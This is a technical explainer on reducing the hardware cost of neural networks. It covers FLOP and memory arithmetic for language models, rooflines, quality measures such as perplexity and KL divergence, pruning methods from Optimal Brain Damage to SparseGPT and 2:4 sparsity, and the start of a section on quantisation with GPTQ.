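# How neural networks have been made to need less hardware, and whether AI systems can find similar savings in themselves

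## What it costs to train and run a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, a computer repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The networks that use the most hardware today are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and every answer it gives afterwards uses more chip time. Since the 1980s researchers have looked for ways to get the same results from less hardware, such as removing weights, storing them in fewer bits, training small networks to imitate large ones, or doing less computation on each piece of text. More recently AI systems have begun to find such savings as well, and people disagree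 about how far this could go. How much a given saving is worth depends on which parts of training and running a network use the most hardware, which takes a little arithmetic to work out.

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer stores its weights in a grid, or matrix. To compute each output number, it multiplies the incoming list, entry by entry, with one row of the grid and adds up the products. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers also contain a step called attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come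 next. To write text, software uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

### Counting the arithmetic

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Each of these operations is a FLOP (floating-point operation), so running a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count for running a model and 6N per token for training. The extra 4N comes from the backward pass, in which the computer works from the output back to the input to find how the error would change if each number changed. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online book *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), shows that every matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more of the same size in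 the backward pass. One computes how the layer's weights affect the error, and the other computes how the layer's inputs affect it, which is needed to continue to the previous layer. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

The rules assume a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token. For a mixture of experts, where only some sub-networks run for any one token, *UberWeb* (2026) follows the usual practice and counts only the active weights as N. The rules also leave out attention's comparisons between pairs of tokens, which grow with the length of the text. This omission is small for short texts. In a model that represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, the comparisons add about 6 percent to the computation at 4,096 tokens and equal the rest of it only at around 65,000 tokens.

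Take a dense model with 70 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Running it costs 140 billion FLOP per token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did, costs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A real run of the same size came out close to that. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, puts the total at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, before counting failures and downtime. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most of this work.)

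Converting FLOP to hours requires a guess at what fraction of their peak speed the chips reach. The H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 training achieved 38 to 43 percent of the peak. At 40 percent, the 70-billion-weight run would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours. Apertus took more GPU-hours than that, so its chips ran further below their peak.

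### Capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic speed

FLOP counts alone are a poor predictor of the cost of running a model, because a GPU has three separate limits: how many bytes its memory can hold (capacity), how many bytes per second it can move from that memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic (bandwidth), and how many operations per second those circuits can do. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth. Its datasheet also lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, but that rate applies only when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern. On ordinary matrices the rate is half as high, about 989 trillion.

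At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the example model takes up 140 GB, which is too much for one H100 to hold. Memory speed is also a limit, because the GPU must read every weight from memory to produce each new token. Reading 140 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes about 42 milliseconds of GPU time, while the arithmetic for the same token takes 0.14 milliseconds at full speed. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not produce text any faster. Splitting the weights between two GPUs can cut the time per token to 21 milliseconds at best, but the total GPU time is still 42 milliseconds.

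Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the model to about 35 GB, so it fits on one GPU and takes about 10 milliseconds to read. In practice, the size and read time will be somewhat higher, because 4-bit formats also store scales, extra numbers that convert the short codes back into ordinary values. The number of multiplications doesn't change.

Memory also has to hold something besides weights. In the attention step the model uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, and they do not change once computed. Software keeps them in a KV cache so that it need not reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache takes

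2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token, where a head is one of several parallel copies of the attention step. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, which makes about 328 kB per token at 16 bits. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the totals as 1.3 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128K. Their review argues that memory is now the scarce resource in a commercial sense too, citing the International Energy Agency on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 and that the agency expects to last at least through 2027.

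### Prefill, decode and the roofline

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Both phases require 2N FLOP per token, but they differ in how much computation the chip does for each byte it reads.

During prefill, the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for every token in the prompt. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the example model needs 280 trillion FLOP, which takes an H100 about 280 milliseconds at full speed. Reading the weights still takes 42 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. During decode for one user, the chip uses each weight for only one token before moving on to the next weight, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

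The roofline is the standard way to put this in one formula. Call the number of FLOP per byte moved the arithmetic intensity, I. Then

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × I).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a line that slopes upward and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is the intensity at which the chip's arithmetic and its memory reads take equal time. For the H100, that is 989 trillion FLOP per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 295 FLOP per byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and requires two FLOP per token, so the intensity of a large matrix multiplication is about equal to the number of tokens processed each time the weights are read. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the crossover for this chip at 298 tokens. If the weights are stored in 4 bits and the arithmetic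 stays at 16, the crossover drops to about 75 tokens. Smaller weights do little to speed up a long prefill, because reading the weights isn't the bottleneck there.

Operators bring decode closer to the roofline's corner by batching, or producing the next token for many users in one pass. Suppose 32 users each have a conversation of 4,096 tokens. The GPUs read the 140 GB of weights once for all of them, plus 43 GB of KV caches, which takes about 55 milliseconds of GPU time. That is 1.7 milliseconds per token, compared with 42 for a single user. Commercial language models are cheap mostly because of this kind of sharing, but it has a limit. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, points out that users can share the weights but not the caches, so a larger batch brings more cache to read and attention stays bandwidth-bound throughout decode. By How To Scale Your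 Model's calculations for Llama 3 70B, reading the weights takes most of the time in small batches and reading the caches takes most of it in large ones, so memory bandwidth limits the speed in both cases.

Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic and decode by memory bandwidth, but this depends on prompt length and batch size. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised chips for the two phases, finds that a prompt of 64 tokens makes prefill more sensitive to bandwidth, and that large batches bring decode closer to being limited by arithmetic. In typical use, the two phases still differ widely. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decode moves roughly 100 times more bytes per FLOP than prefill in Qwen3, a model from Alibaba.

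The roofline gives a minimum time, and real systems can take much longer. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode in models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs. In the main test, the L4, a card with modest bandwidth, reached 81 percent of the speed that its memory allows, while the H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27 percent of its own limit. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer spends launching each kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Consistent with this explanation, recording the launches once and replaying them made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. But by Chen's numbers, this saved only about 3 of the 11 milliseconds by which the H100 exceeded its minimum time, so something else must account for most of the gap. A 70-billion-weight model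 keeps each kernel busy for longer and would probably come closer to the minimum, though Chen did not test one.

In the same study, 4-bit weights did not always make the model much faster. On the L4, one step took 62 milliseconds at 16 bits, and 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds with three 4-bit implementations. All three shrank the stored weights by about the same factor, but only the fastest had kernels that turned most of that reduction into a speedup on that card.

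### What it means to keep the quality

Claims about savings usually specify that the model's quality stays the same, or nearly the same. Three measures of quality are common, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that training minimises, measured here on a test text. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Small changes can matter more than they appear to. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by only about 5 percent, so a 5 percent rise in loss from compression does about as much harm as training the model at half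 the size. This comparison is rough, and the fits come from models of at most 1.5 billion weights. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way, which a compressed model and its original normally do.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. It is closer to what users want, but coarser. A model can become much less sure of its answers without any of them changing. It can also get 50 questions out of 1,000 wrong that it used to get right, get 50 others newly right by luck, and finish with the same score.

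KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the compressed model with the original directly. At each position, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over every possible next token, where p is the original's probability for that token and q is the compressed model's. The sum is zero only when p and q are equal for every token.

A compressed model's predictions can change without affecting its perplexity or accuracy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and the compressed model swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. Perplexity at this position is 2 for both models, and both rank the correct token first, so their accuracy is also the same. But the KL divergence is about 0.42, and anyone who samples text from the two models will notice that they make different mistakes. An answer can also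 change while the KL divergence stays almost at zero. If the two leading answers to a question have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny shift in the weights can reverse their order.

KL divergence suits compression, where the aim is to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. It can't show whether a newly trained model is better than an old one, because improvements and faults both increase it. None of the three measures can establish whether a model is still good for its job. How To Scale Your Model calls loss and benchmark scores "only proxies", and compression can do damage that the usual benchmarks don't detect.

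### Three kinds of saving

*Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (Girija, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main methods for shrinking a trained model: pruning, which removes weights; quantisation, which stores them in fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Such methods are needed for models like DeepSeek-V3, which takes 1.34 TB of GPU memory at 16 bits by the paper's figure. They change the model's outputs, so a claimed saving means little without a measure of quality.

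Other methods run the same model faster without changing its output, apart from rounding. Two examples are the KV cache and FlashAttention, a way of computing attention. The straightforward way to compute attention writes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens to memory, then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the keys and values in chunks and keeps only a running maximum, a running sum and a running result, which are enough to compute the exact answer. It uses about the same number of FLOP but moves far fewer bytes to and from memory. Testing methods like these requires little more than timing them and checking that the outputs match.

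Developers can also train an equally good model with less computation. The best-known case concerns how to divide a fixed amount of computation, 6ND, between weights and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in computation for more weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that the large models of the time had been trained on too little text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and needed only about a quarter of the computation per token to run. Testing a claim of this kind requires training models both ways, which is expensive, and the answer can depend on the scale of the test.

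Reducing the computation used in training can increase the computation needed to run the model. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per weight, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this is optimal only for a fixed training budget. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight. By the Chinchilla rule, a larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower loss with the same training computation, but its extra weights would require more computation for every token in use. By the two cost rules, the 70-billion-weight model uses as much arithmetic on its first 45 trillion tokens of service as it did in training, so a developer who expects to serve more than that has good reason to train a small model well past the Chinchilla ratio.

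## Removing weights by pruning

Pruning removes weights from a trained network by setting them to zero and keeping them there. The 70-billion-weight model from the previous section takes 140 GB at 16 bits, so removing half of its weights could save up to 70 GB and half of the arithmetic. The saving is usually smaller, and depends on how many weights the model can lose without getting worse and whether the chip can take advantage of the zeros.

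### Which weight costs least to remove

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It goes wrong when the error is very sensitive to a small weight. One could instead delete each weight in turn and measure the error again, but this takes a full pass over the data for every weight. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the result of that test from derivatives. If each weight i changes by δ_i, the training error changes by about

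ΔE ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ H_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ H_ij δ_i δ_j, where the last sum is over pairs with i ≠ j.

Here g_i is the slope of the error with respect to weight i. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, whose entry H_ij gives the change in the slope for weight i as weight j changes. At the end of training the network is near a minimum, so the slopes are about zero and the first sum drops out. Le Cun and his co-authors also ignored the last sum, which covers interactions between weights, and all terms beyond the second order. Deleting weight i means δ_i = −w_i, so its estimated cost is

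½ H_ii w_i².

Deleting a weight increases the error a lot if the weight is large or if the error curves steeply as the weight changes. Magnitude pruning amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same for every weight. Computing the curvature H_ii for every weight takes about as much work as computing the gradient once.

Le Cun and colleagues tried the score on a network with 2,578 weights that read handwritten zip-code digits. The summed scores predicted the real increase in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 percent of the weights. Beyond that, the real error grew faster than predicted, partly because the score leaves out interactions between weights. With retraining after the deletions, they could remove about 60 percent of the weights with almost no change in performance on the training or test data.

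In 1993, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the interactions back in. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and moves all the others to compensate. For a candidate weight q, it looks for the changes δ that minimise ½ δᵀHδ on the condition that δ_q = −w_q. A Lagrange multiplier gives the solution:

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹), at a cost of w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq).

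Take a network with two weights, w = (1.0, 0.8), and the Hessian

H = [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]].

The Optimal Brain Damage score for deleting the second weight is ½ × 2 × 0.8² = 0.64. The large off-diagonal entry means that the two weights have nearly the same effect, so changing the first can make up for much of the loss of the second. The entry [H⁻¹]₂₂ is 2 / (4 − 3.24), or about 2.63, which makes the corrected score 0.64 / 5.26, or about 0.12. The formula for δ raises the first weight from 1.0 to 1.72. With only two weights, both scores are always lower for the same one, so the benefit comes entirely from adjusting the weight that remains. With three or more, the two scores can rank the weights differently.

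Hassibi and Stork compared three pruning methods on a nine-weight network trained on XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a harmless weight from every starting point they tried. On the MONK's problems, three small benchmarks of logical rules, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 at the same accuracy.

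H has one entry for every pair of weights, so for large models it is far too big for any computer to store. It has over 6 million entries for the digit network and would have about 5 × 10²¹ for a model with 70 billion weights.

### Deep Compression and lottery tickets

As networks grew, researchers went back to magnitude pruning and relied on retraining to recover the lost accuracy. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Pool, Tran and Dally repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and trained the rest further. They cut two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, to a ninth and a thirteenth of their weights without losing accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. In *Deep Compression* (2016), Han, Mao and Dally also replaced the remaining weights with a small set of shared values and stored the most common values with the shortest codes. AlexNet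 shrank from 240 MB to 6.9 MB and VGG-16 from 552 MB to 11.3 MB, again with no loss of accuracy. Both networks were unusually easy to shrink because about nine tenths or more of their weights were in a few large layers at the end, and later designs left out most of those layers.

If a tenth of the weights is enough, training only that tenth from the beginning would take less computation, but attempts to do so had produced worse networks. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suggested that the starting values were the cause. They proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can be trained alone from its original starting values to the same accuracy in no more steps. To find one, they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and repeated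 the cycle.

In a network of 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached its best validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6 percent still did about as well as the original. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and lost accuracy much earlier in the pruning when Frankle and Carbin gave them new random starting values. The procedure doesn't save any training, though, because removing 20 percent of the remaining weights per round takes about seven rounds to get down to 21 percent, and each round needs its own training run.

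The original claim also did not hold reliably on larger networks. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began. With rewinding, a subnetwork with 20 percent of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, could start from epoch 6 of 90 and match the full network on ImageNet. But this still requires training the dense network first, and *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) points out that doing so gives up the hoped-for saving in training memory. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) got lottery tickets in large networks to work from their true starting values by using a more stable training method. These tickets seemed to retrain to the same region of solutions that the dense run had found, and they concluded that the tickets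 could not have been found without that run. Lottery tickets have therefore not reduced the resources needed for training, although the experiments do show that the starting values matter.

### Pruning language models in one pass

Retraining a model with 175 billion weights after every round of pruning is too expensive for almost anyone. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, avoided it by returning to Optimal Brain Surgeon and applying it to one layer at a time. Instead of the error of the whole network, they minimised the change in each layer's output. For a weight matrix W and a sample of inputs X, the task is to find a mask M of zeros and ones and new weights Ŵ that minimise

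‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formulas of Hassibi and Stork hold without approximation. The Hessian for each row of W is XXᵀ, apart from a constant factor. It has one row and one column per input to the layer, a few thousand of each, and it is the same for every row of W.

When rows lose different weights, each row needs its own inverse matrix. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right and compensating for a deleted weight only with weights further to the right, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. Using fewer weights makes the compensation somewhat weaker, but the method can prune a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on a single GPU. It uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon score to choose which weights to delete, 128 columns at a time.

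Frantar and Alistarh tested it on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The perplexities on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, were as follows (2:4 is a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights):

| Model | Intact | Magnitude, 50% zeros | SparseGPT, 50% zeros | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | 14.20 |
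| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

Magnitude pruning ruins these models, while SparseGPT removes half of the weights from the largest ones with no measurable loss of accuracy. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that large models are easier to prune because they have more weights than they need. OPT-175B is plausibly an example, because Meta trained it on about one token per weight, a small fraction of what the Chinchilla rule recommends.

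Why magnitude does so badly here becomes clearer from Wanda, a simpler method by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. In large language models a few of the numbers that pass between layers are about 100 times bigger than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, and a weight of 2 on an input of 1 contributes only 2, yet magnitude pruning would delete the first. Wanda scores the weight from input j to output i as

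|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j in a sample of text, and deletes the lowest scores separately for each output. Squared, this is the Optimal Brain Damage score for the layer's output error, so the 1990 idea turned out to need only a more local definition of error. Wanda does not adjust the surviving weights, and computing its scores can be 300 times faster than in SparseGPT.

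Setting half of LLaMA-7B's weights to zero with Wanda lowered its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 60.0 to 54.2 percent. SparseGPT lowered it to 54.9 percent, and magnitude pruning to 46.9 percent. On LLaMA-2-70B, Sun and colleagues found no real loss with either Wanda or SparseGPT. However, accuracy is less sensitive to pruning than perplexity. With Wanda, LLaMA-65B lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, while its perplexity rose by 1.01, according to Zhu, Li and colleagues in *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (2024).

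Pruning much more than half of a model's weights is difficult. SparseGPT could remove about 60 percent of OPT-175B's weights with little increase in perplexity. SparseGPT and Wanda both remove the same share of weights from every layer, though some layers have more of the large, important inputs than others. OWL, introduced in *Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2023), counts the weights in each layer whose Wanda-style score is several times the layer's average, and removes fewer weights from layers that have many of them. With 70 percent of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, this lowered perplexity by about 61 points for Wanda and about 7 for SparseGPT. Perplexity was still around 20 or higher, compared with below 6 for the unpruned model, so removing 70 percent remained impractical. Removing 90 percent makes a model useless. The survey by Zhu and colleagues lists a perplexity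 increase of about 20,800 for LLaMA-65B at that level with another one-shot method.

### Scattered zeros and the 2:4 pattern

A model with half of its weights at zero often runs no faster on a GPU. The chip gets most of its speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, and multiplying by zero takes them as long as multiplying by any other number. To skip the zeros, software has to pack the remaining weights together, record where each one belongs, and fetch the matching inputs from irregular places in memory. When half the weights are zero, this usually takes longer than multiplying by the zeros. CPUs handle irregular work better. In DeepSparse, a program for running sparse networks on CPUs, models that OWL had pruned to 70 percent zeros ran 2.6 times as fast as the originals.

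Since its Ampere generation of 2020, NVIDIA has built GPUs that can skip zeros in one fixed pattern. In this 2:4 format, every group of four consecutive weights has at most two nonzero values. The chip stores those two values and a 2-bit position for each. When it multiplies, it uses the positions to pick the two matching inputs out of four, so it processes twice as many inputs per step. The doubled speed on NVIDIA's H100 datasheet comes from this format.

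The 2:4 format also has to store the positions of the weights it keeps. At 16 bits, each group of four weights needs 2 × 16 bits for the two values kept and 2 × 2 bits for their positions, which makes 36 bits, or 9 per original weight. The 140 GB model therefore shrinks to about 79 GB rather than 70. That fits on an 80 GB H100 but leaves almost no room for a KV cache. Rounding every weight to 8 bits shrinks the model to 70 GB without removing any weights. The positions take up a larger share of the space when the values are shorter. With 4-bit values, 2:4 needs 3 bits per original weight, so it saves only a quarter.

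Measured speedups are also less than twofold. *D²Prune* (2026) timed the matrix multiplications of LLaMA-2-7B on an A100, an Ampere GPU, and found a speedup of about 1.3 times. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) measured speedups of 1.4 to 1.6 times at 16 bits on three newer GPUs processing long prompts. But in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, an 8-billion-weight model in 2:4 format processed prompts only about as fast as the unpruned one. For a single user, it generated text more slowly, at 115 tokens per second compared with 136.

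### Removing heads, channels and layers

Structured pruning removes larger parts of the network: an attention head, a channel (one number in the list that a layer passes on, along with all its weights), or a complete layer. The remaining network is smaller but still dense, so it needs no stored positions or special hardware, and it saves arithmetic and memory on any chip. Removing layers or key-value heads also shrinks the KV cache, which has an entry for each of them. Deleting individual weights can't do this. Le Cun and colleagues used a form of structured pruning in 1990. Their scores suggested that large groups of weights were expendable, so they removed the second-to-last layer of an earlier digit network, which halved its weights. Squared error on new digits rose by 50 percent, but the network classified slightly more of them correctly.

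The drawback is that removing a whole head or layer usually removes some weights that matter. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, a structured method called FLAP raises the perplexity of LLaMA-65B by 7.09 when it removes half of the model, while Wanda, which removes the same share as scattered weights, raises it by 1.01. SliceGPT removes a smaller share, 30 percent of LLaMA-2-70B, which raises perplexity by 1.73 and makes the model 1.87 times as fast. These numbers come from the papers that introduced each method, so they are only roughly comparable, but the difference between FLAP and Wanda is large enough to take seriously.

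Developers tend to use structured pruning first, then retrain the smaller network, usually with the original as a teacher. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies this combination to a Polish language model.

### Pruning current models

Recent models appear to be harder to prune than OPT was. Deleting weights in the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT, without retraining, raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity from 10.9 to 14.2. When Qin did the same to Llama-3.1-8B, with its numbers stored in 8 bits, perplexity rose from 6.4 to 17.8, and accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell from 55 percent to 3. Storing the intact model in 8 bits had hardly changed its perplexity, so the deletions caused nearly all of the damage. A likely reason is that the newer model has fewer redundant weights, because Meta trained it on close to 2,000 tokens per weight and OPT-6.7B on fewer than 30. Neither study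 tested this explanation.

Quantisation is the main alternative to pruning, and Qin compared the two at equal memory, including the memory needed to record the positions of the remaining weights. For random weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the two smallest of every four hold 13 percent of the total squared size. Deleting them, as 2:4 pruning does, causes a relative error of 36 percent, and storing the remaining weights more precisely cannot reduce it. A dense 5-bit format takes the same space as 2:4 with 8-bit values, and its error is only 5.5 percent. The gap narrows at fewer bits but remained at the smallest size tested, about 3 bits per weight. At that size, 2:4 with 4-bit values raised the perplexity of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 7.2 to 23.0, while a dense 3-bit format raised it to 12.4.

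Frantar and Alistarh had found the opposite on OPT-175B in 2023. Keeping half of the weights at 4 bits gave a perplexity of 8.29, which was better than the 8.68 from keeping all of them at 3 bits. They could prune weights in any position, and their model was much larger and much less thoroughly trained than Qin's. Qin's result is the better guide to current models on GPUs, though it comes from two models of about 8 billion weights, and pruning may still do better at larger sizes.

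2:4 pruning does help in one situation, when a model already runs in 8 bits on an H100. The H100's tensor cores have no 4-bit floating-point mode, so reducing precision again wouldn't make the arithmetic faster. Qin tested Sparse-Llama, a 2:4 version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens. In 8 bits, it processed prompts 27 percent faster than the intact 8-bit model and generated text 18 percent faster for a single user. Its GSM8K accuracy was not significantly different, but a test of 250 questions could easily miss a drop of a few points. Its perplexity was still 8.2, against 6.4 for the intact model. That means its loss was 14 percent higher, well above the 5 percent increase from halving a model's weights in the fits of Kaplan and colleagues.

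The same experiments suggest that perplexity can be a poor guide to when to stop retraining. Qin retrained another 2:4 copy on 1 billion tokens. Its perplexity matched Sparse-Llama's, but it solved only half as many GSM8K problems.

On Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer generation, the sparse 4-bit mode has a stricter pattern that keeps or deletes weights in adjacent pairs. This mode ran 1.4 times as fast as dense 4-bit arithmetic, but after the same 1 billion tokens of retraining, the sparse model solved 13 percent of the problems, compared with 46 percent for the dense version. Longer retraining might close some of that gap, as it did for Sparse-Llama.

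Several groups have concluded that removing 50 percent of the weights is too much. *SlideSparse* (2026) proposes milder patterns such as 6:8, in which a quarter of the weights are zero. *SpenseGPT* (2026) describes the strict 50 percent requirement as an obstacle to practical use, because meeting it without a noticeable drop in accuracy takes a lot of training.

Qin reports that the serving software vLLM and LLM Compressor, a companion tool for shrinking models, both dropped support for the 2:4 format in 2026 because few people used it. Hardware still supports the format, including NVIDIA's GPUs and, according to SpenseGPT, chips from AMD and Meta. Structured pruning has a better record in released products. In 2024, for instance, Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and retraining the result with larger models as teachers. The companies behind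 the largest closed models rarely publish how they compress them, so it is hard to know whether any are pruned.

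## Using fewer bits by quantisation

Quantisation keeps every weight and stores it in fewer bits. The model stays dense, so it avoids the problems GPUs have with scattered zeros. But nearly every weight becomes slightly wrong, and most of the research is about limiting the damage.

### Rounding to a grid

A number stored in b bits can take only 2^b different codes, so 4 bits allow 16. To quantise a group of values, software chooses a step size s, called the scale, and a zero point z, which is the code that stands for zero. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, give the usual formula:

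Q(x) = s × (clamp(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1) − z).

The clamp moves any code outside the range to the nearest end, and the computer stores the result. Subtracting z from the stored code and then multiplying by s turns it back into an approximate value.

Many formats use signed codes and leave out the zero point. With 4 bits, the codes run from −7 to 7, and the scale is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7. For the weights (0.12, −0.50, 0.31, 0.02), the scale is 0.50/7, or about 0.071. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 1.68, −7, 4.34 and 0.28, which round to the codes 2, −7, 4 and 0. Multiplying the codes by the scale gives (0.143, −0.50, 0.286, 0), so each weight is within 0.025 of its original value.

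A zero point helps when the values are not centred on zero. The four values here run from −0.50 to 0.31, so the signed codes 5, 6 and 7 go unused. With a scale of 0.81/15 = 0.054 and a zero point of 9, the codes become 11, 0, 15 and 9, and the step between codes is a quarter smaller. But the kernel then has to correct for the zero point when it multiplies.

If an outlier of 8.0 replaces the −0.50, the signed scale rises to 8/7, or about 1.14, and the other three weights all round to zero. The usual protection is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. A 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point for every 128 weights add 0.16 bits per weight, which brings the 70-billion-weight example model from 35 GB to 36.4 GB. Smaller groups are more accurate but need more scales. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that OPT-175B with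 2-bit weights had a perplexity of 9.58 with groups of 128 and 8.94 with groups of 32, against 8.34 for the original model. The smaller groups raised the average from about 2.2 to 2.6 bits per weight.

### Quantising weights alone, or activations too

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Researchers write W4A16 for a model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The kernel reads the 4-bit weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits inside the chip, and multiplies as before. This reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic, so it speeds up single-user decode. Prefill doesn't get faster, and the expansion may slow it down.

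Quantisation speeds up the arithmetic only if both the weights and the activations are short numbers. Tensor cores process 8-bit numbers at about twice the rate of 16-bit ones, so with W8A8 an H100 could process a 2,000-token prompt in about 140 milliseconds instead of 280. Decode with large batches can also be faster. Activations are harder to quantise than weights because they have far worse outliers and the GPU has to round them as it computes them. Weights are the same for every user, so software can spend hours choosing good codes for them in advance.

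### Rounding the weights well

The simplest method rounds every weight to its nearest code. This keeps each weight's error small, but the quality of the model depends on the layer's output, where the errors can add up or cancel. GPTQ therefore minimises the error in the layer's output, as SparseGPT does for pruning, and uses the same update from Optimal Brain Surgeon. After rounding weight q, it changes the weights that it has not yet rounded by

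δ = −((w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹),

where quant(w_q) is the rounded value. Pruning is the special case in which the rounded value is zero.

For example, two weights might be worth 2.4 and 3.4 steps, with the Hessian from the pruning example, [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]]. Nearest rounding gives 2 and 3. Both are 0.4 too low, and because the weights have nearly the same effect, the errors add up. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 2, then raises the second by 0.9 × 0.4 to 3.76, which rounds to 4. The second weight is now further from its original value, but the estimated error, ½ δᵀHδ, falls from 0.61 to 0.09.

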